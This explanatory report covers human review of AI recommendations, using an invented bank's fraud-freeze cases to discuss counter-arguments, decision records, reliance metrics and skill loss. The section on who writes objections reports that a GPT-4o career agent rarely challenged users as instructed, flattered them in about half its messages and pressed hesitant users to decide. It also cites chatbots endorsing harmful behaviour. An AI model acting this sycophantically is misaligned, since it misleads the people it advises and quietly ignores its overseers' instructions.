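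The pairs were also simulated, so nobody in the datasets knew that a colleague might settle their case. People who do know might take less care. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again.

### One disputed freeze

Suppose a customer of the invented bank sends £4,200 in three payments to someone she added as a payee yesterday. Ines opens the file without seeing the AI's recommendation. She notes that the payee is new, but also that the customer changed her address last week. She enters "leave open" with 70% confidence and gives the reason "probably a deposit and first month's rent". The software then locks her answer.

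Under the judge-first procedure, Ines then sees that the AI recommends a freeze. If its only reason is that the payee is new, which she had already considered, she has little reason to change her mind. But if it adds that two other customers reported the same payee for fraud this week, she can look up those reports and change her mind for a good reason. Her locked note records what she had already considered, so she and any manager who reads the record later can easily see whether the AI gave her new information.

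Under the tiebreaker procedure, Ines never sees the AI's recommendation. Her answer conflicts with it, so the file goes to Priya, who doesn't know which answer was whose. Priya decides and is the named approver for this case; if Ines had agreed with the AI, Ines would have been the approver. This protects Priya from anchoring, but it counts the AI's answer as a vote while discarding its reasons. Neither officer will know about the two fraud reports unless the bank puts them in the file.

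The bank would also have to consider that a tiebreak happens only when the first officer wants to leave an account open, because the AI recommends freezing every flagged account. Priya, as the tiebreaker, is in the same position as a second officer who reviews only rejected freezes and can reinstate them. As before, that would nearly eliminate missed frauds but raise wrong freezes from 40 to 64 a month.

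A bank that cares most about fraud losses would probably accept that tradeoff, while one that worries about customers missing their rent might keep the judge-first procedure and let Ines decide. A bank that uses the tiebreaker could soften its effect by holding only the disputed £4,200 until Priya has ruled, so the customer can still use the rest of her money.

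## Requiring the strongest case against each recommendation

When Ines opens the disputed £4,200 file, the AI recommends freezing the account and lists only reasons to freeze it. She has already thought of a reason to leave it open, but Tom, who approves freezes without opening the history, would see only the case for freezing. Under the counter-argument requirement, both would also see the strongest case against a freeze.

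### A weak objection and a strong one

A counter-argument is the best available reason that a recommendation is wrong. It has to be specific to the case and come with the evidence that would settle the question. Suppose the customer's three payments were for £450, £1,800 and £1,950. A weak counter-argument would be:

> This recommendation may be incorrect. Customers sometimes make unusual payments for legitimate reasons. Please review the account carefully.

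A strong one would be:

> These payments may be for a rented flat. The customer changed her address last week. If the rent is £1,950 a month, the payments match one week's rent to hold the flat (£450), the rest of a five-week deposit (£1,800) and the first month's rent (£1,950). A fake landlord could ask for the same amounts, so the match doesn't rule out fraud. You could check the land register to see who owns the flat at her new address.

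The weak version is true of all 1,000 recommendations the AI makes in a month, so it can't help an officer find the 100 wrong ones. The strong version gives Ines another explanation for the same payments, along with its weak point and a fact to look up. If the payee is neither the owner nor the owner's agent, the freeze was probably right.

Other items on the screen can look similar but serve different purposes. An explanation gives the reasons for the recommendation, such as a new payee and three payments in quick succession. A confidence score doesn't show Ines what might be wrong with this particular freeze. A second opinion is another answer to the same question, and it may agree with the first. If a second model also recommends a freeze, Ines still hasn't seen a reason to doubt either recommendation.

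A counter-argument has to oppose the recommendation even when the recommendation is right, as it is in 900 of 1,000 cases at the bank. In many of those cases, an honest counter-argument will be short. For example, it might be that the customer could have bought a phone abroad, but there is no sign in the file that she has travelled.

The evidence matters at least as much as the argument. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online participants an AI's verdicts on factual claims and asked them to either use each verdict or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. They named those documents as the most useful source whether or not the AI was right, and whether or not it was certain. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but still relied on them when the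 explanation seemed flawed. In earlier research cited in the paper, the sources were behind links, and people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. The bank should therefore put the land register entry in the file, not just a link to it.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers studied this idea long before AI could write objections. In what they call the expert approach, staff analyse a problem and propose a strategy, which managers use to make their decision. An officer ruling on an AI's recommendation is in much the same position. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* compares the expert approach with devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, two methods that introduce conflict.

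According to Cosier, the main difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry is that only dialectical inquiry requires someone to specify an alternative course of action. At the bank, a devil's advocate would argue that the freeze is a mistake. Someone using dialectical inquiry would also have to propose an alternative, such as holding the £4,200 and phoning the customer.

Early studies disagreed about how well devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry work. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised more than 20 years of research as showing that groups perform better with either method than with the expert approach. The counter-argument requirement is closer to devil's advocacy, which is simpler to apply to 48 files a day. But a specific alternative is worth including when there is one, because an officer who is unsure about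 a freeze may not think of a milder option.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more sceptical of appointed devil's advocates. She describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high award, either out of sincere belief or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in participants' responses had to come from whether the dissent was sincere.

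*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their initial view. The 2001 study measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissenters did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who participants knew actually held the assigned view.

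This is a serious problem for the requirement, because an AI that must object to every recommendation is always playing a role, and the officers know it. It's unclear how far the finding applies to software. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* suggests that appointed advocates often fail because they have little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument. A model has no standing among colleagues to protect, so it can press an objection as hard as its instructions require. But the officers may still dismiss the objection because it is compulsory.

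An assigned objection may be more like a sincere one if people put effort into it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm where staff decide to buy a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and answer questions about it. No bank could do that for every freeze, but it could for the policy of treating large payments to new payees as suspicious, which affects hundreds of customers.

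### Considering the opposite

A person can also raise objections to their own view. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. People showed less bias when they were told to consider the opposite, or were given materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, than when they were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

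These results suggest that the weak counter-argument would achieve little, because asking an officer to "review the account carefully" is much like asking her to be fair. A strong counter-argument is closer to the materials Lord and colleagues used, because both present people with the opposite possibility.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor, a figure they had already seen, were less swayed by it. But those experts had to think of the arguments themselves, whereas an officer can skim an objection someone else wrote, just as she can skim a recommendation. If she has already noted the evidence on both sides before seeing the AI's recommendation, the counter-argument can focus on what she missed.

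### Who writes the objection

The easiest way to get objections is to instruct the AI that makes the recommendations to raise them, but a recent audit shows that this can fail completely. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined every conversation from a trial in which young adults discussed their career plans with an agent running on GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date. The trial had two studies with different instructions. In the second, the agent was instructed to ask "gently challenging follow-up questions" and not to be "overly agreeable".

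The agent challenged participants in 1.2% of its messages, compared with 1.1% in the first study, whose instructions didn't mention challenge. More than half of the participants in the second study finished all their sessions without being challenged, while the agent praised or reassured them in 52% of its messages. It was much better at following a rule that anyone could check by counting, and kept 72% of its replies to a limit of two sentences.

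Nobody noticed the missing challenges until the audit, because a polite conversation without objections looks normal. The rate of challenges is uncertain, since the two human coders often disagreed about what counted as one. Their agreement was 0.34, where 1 is perfect, although such scores tend to be low for rare events. But the conclusion would hold even if the true rate were several times higher. Nepal and colleagues tested only two sets of instructions, and they don't claim that every model would behave this way.

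In a study published in *Science* and summarised by Stanford (2026), chatbots were overly agreeable when people asked for advice about personal conflicts, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. A bank's AI might do better because it would be objecting to its own recommendation rather than a person's plans. It could still adjust its objection to suit the officer if it knew her view. The bank can reduce this risk by having the AI write its counter-argument before it sees the officer's first judgment.

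Nepal and colleagues recommend giving a second model the single job of producing one counterpoint per session, then logging and counting the counterpoints it produces. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, offer sample instructions for such a critic. It might present a rival explanation, or show how a small change in the facts would reverse the recommendation. For the £4,200 payments, it might report that the AI would not have recommended a freeze if the customer had added the payee a month earlier. Suh and colleagues haven't tested their instructions. One instruction would also work against the requirement, because it has the critic question users who disagree with the AI, which gives an officer another reason to accept the recommendation.

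A second model doesn't help much if it has the same information as the first. If neither has a record of the customer's change of address, neither can write the strong objection to the freeze. The bank might gain more by giving the second model access to other records than by buying it from a different company.

People can write objections too, but at ten minutes each, 1,000 a month would take about 167 hours, or one more full-time officer. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining human and AI objections in group discussions. Someone who disagrees with the majority can privately message an AI, which rewords the objection and presents it as its own. If nobody sends an objection, the AI writes one. This could protect a junior employee who is afraid to contradict a manager. But it also disguises a sincere objection as an assigned one, which Nemeth's results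 suggest might weaken it.

The bank already has some sincere objections, such as when Ines enters "leave open" and writes "probably a deposit and first month's rent". Under the tiebreaker procedure, the bank could show Priya that note next to the AI's reasons, without revealing who wrote either. Priya would then have arguments from both sides, neither of them role-played.

### Every time, or only when trust is high

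Officers may stop reading objections if every file has one. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with what they call counter-explanations, short texts giving one or two reasons an AI's answer might be wrong. Online participants with degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

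The researchers then compared three groups. One never saw counter-explanations, another saw them on every problem, and the third saw them only after rating their trust above 8. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses. The researchers ran the science task twice, once with a well-calibrated AI and once with an overconfident one.

In all three settings, selective counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20% on problems where trust was high. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%, so people weren't just rejecting more advice indiscriminately.

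Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. With the overconfident AI, high-trust participants who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when one always appears.

This is direct evidence against attaching an objection to every recommendation, but it comes from small groups and one of three settings. The counter-explanations were brief and full of phrases such as "it may be that", and more specific objections, like the one about the flat, might hold people's attention for longer. Some of the benefit may not have come from the arguments, because in another of the experiments, making high-trust participants wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance.

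The experiments suggest that people who trust the AI too little need to see supporting reasons rather than objections. In a further test with a real language model, 30 people saw a counter-explanation when their trust was high and the model's supporting reasons when it was low. Their overreliance at high trust was 42%, compared with 56% among 30 people who saw neither, and their underreliance at low trust was 44%, compared with 65%. At the bank, Tom would see objections to the freeze, while a colleague who rejected almost every recommendation would see the reasons for it.

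This would be hard to run at a bank. Participants learned the right answer after every problem and reported their trust each time, whereas the bank may not know for weeks whether a freeze was right. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record, but their methods were poor at detecting when trust was high or low.

An organisation could instead show only the strong objections automatically. The bank's critic would write a counter-argument for every recommendation, and the bank would store them all, with the weaker ones one click away. An officer would then learn that an objection that appears on her screen is usually worth reading. The critic might rate a good objection as weak, so the bank would need to read some of the hidden ones.

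### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each option without recommending one. He criticises "recommend and defend" systems, in which an AI gives an answer and then explains it, because the explanation describes how the AI reached its conclusion but doesn't necessarily help people reach their own (Koon, 2025, *A Beautiful Mind*).

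Ines would see the evidence for freezing the account in one column and the evidence for leaving it open in another. As with first judgments, the bank would have to mix in unflagged accounts to hide the AI's recommendation.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between designs, but the amount of evidence people wanted before answering "yes" changed. The table shows the change in that threshold compared with people who had no AI. A negative number means people needed less evidence.

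| Design | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The explanation seems to have made the shift larger. The third design is closest to the counter-argument requirement, and its result is discouraging because people needed less evidence even though they could explore other interpretations. They had to look for those interpretations themselves, though, whereas the requirement would give them the best one. People who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no more stable.

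A lower threshold may suit a bank that prefers extra wrong freezes to missed frauds. The danger is that the officers' standard could change without anyone deciding to change it, and an accuracy figure wouldn't show the change.

Evaluative AI also takes longer. Participants averaged 48.5 seconds per judgment without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation. If the bank's ten-minute reviews lengthened in proportion, 1,000 files would take about 280 hours a month instead of 167.

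Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people using evaluative AI typically still don't help produce the evidence. An AI that left the change of address out of the second column would influence Ines without recommending anything. The paper describes an alternative, the reflection machine, which asks questions about a person's own analysis. It might ask Ines what she would expect to see if the landlord were fake. Such questions keep her thinking, but they won't teach her about rental fraud if she doesn't already know about it.

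### When objections do harm

An objection can persuade people to reject good advice. At the bank, the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong. If objections made the officer reject more recommendations regardless of merit, she would let through nine more frauds for every additional innocent customer she spared. Objections are only useful if they make her reject wrong recommendations much more often than right ones.

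A language model can presumably make a bad objection sound convincing, just as it can a bad recommendation. Suh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 306 people made loan decisions with different kinds of AI explanation. A conversational assistant built on a language model gave plausible answers that led people to trust the system even when its predictions were wrong.

False balance is a related worry. If a file contains overwhelming evidence of fraud and the screen gives equal space to both sides, an officer may think the case is close. Some evidence suggests that people can cope with opposing arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between opposing sides than after advice from a single source. Their confidence was also better calibrated, even when they began with strong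 beliefs. But debaters can answer each other, whereas an objection to a freeze usually goes unanswered. The bank could let the AI reply in a sentence, for example by pointing out that two other customers have reported the same payee.

People may also discount an AI that disagrees with them. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people accepted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted their own answers. An officer who already thinks an account should be frozen may read the counter-argument just to find fault with it. There is also a commercial problem, because officers might prefer a system that raises only mild objections. In the study that Stanford summarises, people preferred agreeable chatbots, which left them more convinced that they were right.

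The system also shouldn't keep arguing after the officer decides, because an officer who has read an objection and rejected it has met the requirement. The career agent that Nepal and colleagues audited rarely challenged anyone, but it often pressed people to choose, and it usually asked again when they hesitated. Participants who received more of these demands had more doubts about their plans at the end, though the demands may not have caused the doubts, since indecisive people probably received more of them.

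### Checking the quality of counter-arguments

The bank can begin by counting how many recommendations come with a real counter-argument, since the career agent's failure went unnoticed because nobody kept such a count. People need to be able to apply the definition of a real counter-argument consistently. Nepal and colleagues counted a message as a challenge only if it introduced a doubt, tension or counterpoint that the participant hadn't raised. The bank could require each counter-argument to give a reason to leave the account open, cite a fact in the file, and name something an officer could check.

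Two people would apply the definition separately to the same 100 counter-arguments and compare their answers. If they often disagreed, the bank would need a clearer definition. A model could then grade the rest, but only if it agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. Nepal and colleagues used a similar rule to choose their automated graders.

The bank can use a matching exercise to test whether counter-arguments are specific to their files. It gives an officer five files and their five counter-arguments, with names, dates and amounts removed, and asks her to pair them up. Guessing would get one right on average. If officers do little better, the counter-arguments are probably interchangeable.

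Past cases can show whether the objections identify real mistakes. The bank could take 100 freezes that turned out to be wrong, generate objections using only what was known at the time, and count how many gave the true explanation. It should also generate objections to 100 correct freezes and ask people who don't know the outcomes to rate the strength of all the objections. If objections to correct freezes seem as strong as objections to wrong ones, they can't help an officer tell which freezes are wrong.

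The last test is whether counter-arguments improve decisions. Officers could review past files, with the counter-argument shown in a random half. The officer in the bank's example approves 40% of wrong freezes. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 25%, the bank would need about 150 wrong freezes in each half, which is three months' worth in total. It should also include correct freezes and count how many of them officers reject in each half, because catching 15 more wrong freezes a month might not be worth letting through 100 more frauds.

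## What the decision record contains and what it can show

The bank can run these tests only if it has kept a record of the counter-arguments, the officers' decisions and what later happened to the customers. Kaan Esendemir, who has built AI-assisted workflows for large companies, writes in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* that organisations usually store the final outcome when someone overrides a system but don't always record the disagreement.

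### A complete record

A decision record is the stored account of what the AI recommended, what the person judged and decided, when, and why. The record for Ines's disputed £4,200 file might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and authority | Ines, fraud officer; may freeze or release any personal account | To identify who answers for the decision and confirm that it was hers to make |
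| AI version | Fraud model 4.2 | To find similar cases if this version proves faulty |
| Evidence shown | At first: transaction history, new payee, change of address. Later: two fraud reports, land register entry | To establish what she could have known, and when |
| First judgment | Leave open, 70% confident: "probably a deposit and first month's rent" | To preserve her view from before the AI could influence it |
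| Recommendation | Freeze: new payee, three quick payments, two other customers reported the payee this week | To establish what she was responding to |
| Counter-argument | The amounts match a holding payment, deposit and rent; check who owns the flat | To confirm that she saw the case against freezing |
| Final decision | Freeze | To compare with her first judgment and the recommendation |
| Reason | "Both reports describe the same flat, and the payee doesn't own it" | To explain why she changed her mind |
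| Times | Opened 9:58, first judgment 10:04, recommendation shown 10:04, decision 10:13 | To check the order of events and whether she had time to read |
| Later outcome | Fraud, confirmed three weeks later: the owner had never offered the flat for rent | To learn whether she was right |

The bank should save a copy of the evidence rather than a link to it, because the customer's file may change before anyone investigates. The record includes an authority entry because a name alone doesn't prove that Ines could refuse. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, what triggers an intervention and where to escalate a problem.

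Decision records for AI agents need to be longer because one agent may pass work to another several times before a person sees a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a "decision–action lineage", a chain of entries that runs from the source data to the effects of the action, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

### What a signature proves

A record is weak evidence if someone can quietly rewrite it after a freeze goes wrong. One protection is to let software add entries but never overwrite them, so a correction appears beside the original entry.

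The software can also compute a hash of each record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter of the record. If each new record includes the hash of the one before, then after someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. An administrator who controls the whole system could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor.

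The US Food and Drug Administration has rules on electronic signatures for the companies it regulates. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements* requires each signature to belong to one person, and the organisation must verify that person's identity before issuing it. govinfo's 2020 edition of the same rules lists encryption and digital signatures among the ways to protect a record's authenticity.

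Software makes a digital signature by combining the record's hash with a secret key that only Ines should hold. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that her key signed that exact record. But the check doesn't prove that Ines was at the keyboard, since she may have shared her password. It also doesn't prove that she read the file, and the Cigna doctors' signatures could have passed all of these checks.

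### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under the article, only the logs of remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a result.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, under Article 19 as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

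These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. They would give investigators a history of what the system did, but a provider could satisfy them without storing anyone's first judgment or reasons. Six months may also be too short, because a customer who loses her home after a wrong freeze could easily complain after that.

The UK regulator's advice covers more of what the reviewer did. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI and why, and to record what reviewers considered in making their final decision.

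EU banking law is stricter still about overrides, but only for the ratings that banks give borrowers. The Capital Requirements Regulation, as reproduced by the European Banking Authority (EBA), requires banks to document each override of a model's rating and who was responsible. Banks must then analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, including separately for each person who made overrides.

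### Measuring how someone handles advice

Suppose a fraud officer has recorded 200 decisions, and the bank knows the right answer to each. Her first judgment differed from the AI's in 40 cases, of which the AI was right in 25 and she was right in 15. After seeing the AI's recommendation, she switched to its answer in 20 of the 25 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 15 where she had been right.

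Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that a person adopts after starting with the wrong answer:

20 ÷ 25 = 80%

Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that a person resists after starting with the right answer:

(15 − 9) ÷ 15 = 40%

Her override rate is much less informative. If she kept every answer on which she and the AI agreed, she overrode it 5 times when it was right and 6 times when it was wrong. That is 11 overrides in 200 cases, or 5.5%. Two colleagues with the same first judgments could have the same override rate and very different results:

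| | Good advice adopted | Bad advice resisted | Override rate | Right in the 40 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This officer | 20 of 25 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 5.5% | 26 |
| A colleague who overrides only wrong advice | 25 of 25 (100%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 5.5% | 36 |
| A colleague who overrides only right advice | 14 of 25 (56%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 5.5% | 14 |

The second colleague would have done slightly better by ignoring the AI, since 15 of the first judgments were right. Real agreement rates are just as hard to interpret. VioGén is a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. People Managing People cites an audit which found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time, a rate consistent with any row of the table.

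The two reliance rates also leave out the 160 cases in which the officer and the AI agreed from the start. If both were wrong in five of those, the AI made 20 mistakes in total and she accepted 14, so her overreliance was 70%. A formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the number of correct answers she gave up by all 40 disagreements, which gives 22.5%. Thirteen of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported overreliance, and readers can't compare such figures without checking the definitions.

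*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that someone accepts too much advice. The officer shows the first, because she accepted 94.5% of recommendations from an AI that was right 90% of the time. She doesn't show the second, because she accepted 97% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. She doesn't show the third either, because she didn't give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The first sign is the easiest to measure but the least useful, because an officer could avoid it by rejecting a tenth of all recommendations at random.

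First judgments also let the bank compare the officer with the alternatives. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction so that they can compare the final decisions with those of the person alone, those of the AI alone, and the best anyone could do by combining the two. The officer's first judgments were right in 170 of the 200 cases, the AI's recommendations in 180, and her final decisions in 181, so her review improved on the AI by one case.

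Experiments show why responses to right and wrong advice need separate figures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations showed no sign of helping people tell right advice from wrong.

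*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People adopted good advice more often when an explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the AI's answer. But they resisted bad advice less often with examples than with no explanation. Averaging the rates of adopting good advice and resisting bad advice could have hidden both effects.

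However, rates based on few cases are imprecise. The officer resisted bad advice in 6 of 15 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 64%. If a bank ranked its officers on such figures, their positions would mostly reflect chance.

### Advice about numbers

Some recommendations are numbers, such as how much a customer stands to lose, and a person can move part of the way towards them. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

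weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first estimates a loss of £4,000, the AI suggests £6,000 and she settles on £5,500, the weight is 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.75. Zero means that she ignored the advice and one means that she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down.)

Averages can mislead here too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. In its experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, and the most common strategy was a simple compromise between their first estimate and the machine's. But someone who ignored the advice 70% of the time and adopted it fully the other 30% would also have a mean weight of 0.3, without ever compromising, so the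 bank should look at the spread of weights as well as the mean.

The direction of the change also matters. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses a version of the formula that ignores it. In its example, a person estimates a flight distance at 400 km, hears advice of 500 km and answers 450 km, which gives a weight of 0.5. A person who moved away from the advice, to 350 km, would get the same score.

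No version measures whether the advice was good. If the customer's true loss was £4,200, giving the advice a weight of 0.75 made the officer's estimate worse.

### Test cases with known answers

Wrong recommendations are uncommon, so the bank may wait months before it has seen an officer handle enough of them. It can shorten the wait by adding old files with known answers as test cases. Anthropic did something similar when it swapped a dangerous command into its testers' coding sessions.

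The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests inserting such anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, as long as the tests don't harm their work or the public. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

The bank might add 40 test files a month, about two a day, half of them with incorrect recommendations. It should use real mistakes the AI has made, because mistakes invented by staff may be easier to spot. It also needs the files with correct recommendations, or an officer could pass by rejecting everything. The software has to keep decisions on test files from affecting real accounts.

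If an officer catches 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations in the first month, her true catch rate could be between about 39% and 78%. After six months at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 51% to 68%. Officers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. If they can recognise a test from its old dates or familiar names, they will take more care with it than with their other work.

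### Outcomes nobody learns

Test files come from cases where the correct answer became known, and those may be the easier ones. An innocent customer whose account is frozen usually phones the bank, but a few give up and move to a competitor. If the bank then records the case as fraud because an officer froze the account, it is using the officer's decision as evidence that the decision was right. The problem is worse in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

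The outcome field should therefore allow "unknown", and the record should give the source of any answer. The bank can then calculate how much the missing outcomes could change its results. Suppose the officer had five more disagreements with unknown outcomes and switched to the AI's answer in all five. If the AI was wrong each time, she resisted bad advice in 6 of 20 cases, or 30%, rather than 40%.

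An organisation can also look for missing outcomes. A recruiter could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the AI ranked near the bottom. A bank can't responsibly release suspected frauds at random, but it can pick closed cases at random and investigate them thoroughly. The EDPS also recommends documenting how often operators agree with each other. If they often disagree, some of them must be wrong, but they could also agree and all be wrong.

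### Blame for overriding but not for agreeing

A log can discourage the independent judgment it is supposed to measure. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. People Managing People points out that only an override created a record that somebody had to answer for.

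Regulators can add to this pressure. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires institutions to limit how often and how far staff override their models. Staff must document and justify each override and get it approved. The risk department must review overrides by business teams before they take effect.

Overrides are worth checking because a loan officer might improve a friend's credit rating, or staff might make an accurate model's results worse. Under European banking guidelines reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should compare a model's performance before and after overrides. This is a fair test because it can show that overrides improved the results as well as that they worsened them.

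But a manager who checked only the 11 overrides in the 200-case example would find the officer's five wrong ones and miss the 14 wrong recommendations she accepted. The bank should therefore require a reason for every decision. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs. A random tenth of the officer's 189 acceptances would contain only one or two of the 14 mistakes, so the bank should sample a larger share of the cases in which she switched.

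### Self-protective records and surveillance

Officers who expect blame will write to protect themselves. "I considered all the available evidence" could go in any file and gives an investigator nothing to check. Requiring longer reasons would probably add words but nothing more to check. The bank could instead ask officers for one fact that decided the case and where they found it. It should also avoid making officers tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed everything, because if they had no time to do so, the box mainly protects the bank.

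An officer may sincerely give a reason that isn't the real one, as with the analysts who repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. The locked first judgment allows only a partial check, by recording what the officer had considered by then. To find out what influences its officers, the bank would have to run an experiment, such as hiding the AI's confidence score in a random half of cases. Even when a written reason doesn't fully explain a decision, it is still useful because the customer can challenge it.

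The same records let managers watch staff minute by minute. Officers may hurry if they think slow reviews count against them, or leave files open while doing something else if they think fast reviews do. The AI Act offers some protection, because Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, but that wouldn't cover a manager who ranks officers in an ordinary spreadsheet.

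The bank could report the measures for whole teams and open one person's records only after a complaint or a worrying pattern. That would make a careless officer harder to find, but it would fit the EDPS's advice to respond to failures by looking for their underlying causes. The times in a record can show, for example, that an officer had four minutes to read a file that needed fifteen.

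## Working without the AI to maintain and measure judgment

The invented bank's records show how its officers respond to the AI's advice, but not how they would cope if the AI went down for a week, or whether they know enough about fraud to notice when the AI starts making new kinds of mistake. To find that out, the bank has to let them decide some cases without the AI.

Unaided work can maintain a skill or measure it, and these purposes need different designs. Suppose Ines is bad at recognising rental payments. To give her practice, the bank should pick plenty of rental cases, tell her the right answer after each one and have Priya explain what she missed. To measure how good she is, it should pick cases at random, hold back the answers until she has finished and let nobody help. Her practice score would be a poor guide to her normal work, because the cases were unusually hard and she was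 learning as she went. The test would give her too little practice, because a random selection might include only two rental cases in a month.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill one should have developed, and mis-skilling, which is acquiring a flawed skill that looks like a real one. Suppose Priya read transaction histories for ten years before the bank bought its AI, and Tom joined afterwards. Priya may be getting rusty, which practice could fix. Tom may never have learned to read a history, in which case he needs teaching. Testing only for falling scores would miss his problem, because his score was never high. He may also have learned a bad rule from the AI's recommendations, such as treating every new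 payee as a sign of fraud.

Several experiments suggest that people can do better work with an AI without learning much from it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those without one. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the junior lawyers' drafts more than the senior lawyers'. When the lawyers later worked without it, the seniors kept most of the advantage, but the juniors showed no average gain. A manager who saw only the assisted drafts would probably have concluded that the juniors were learning faster than the seniors.

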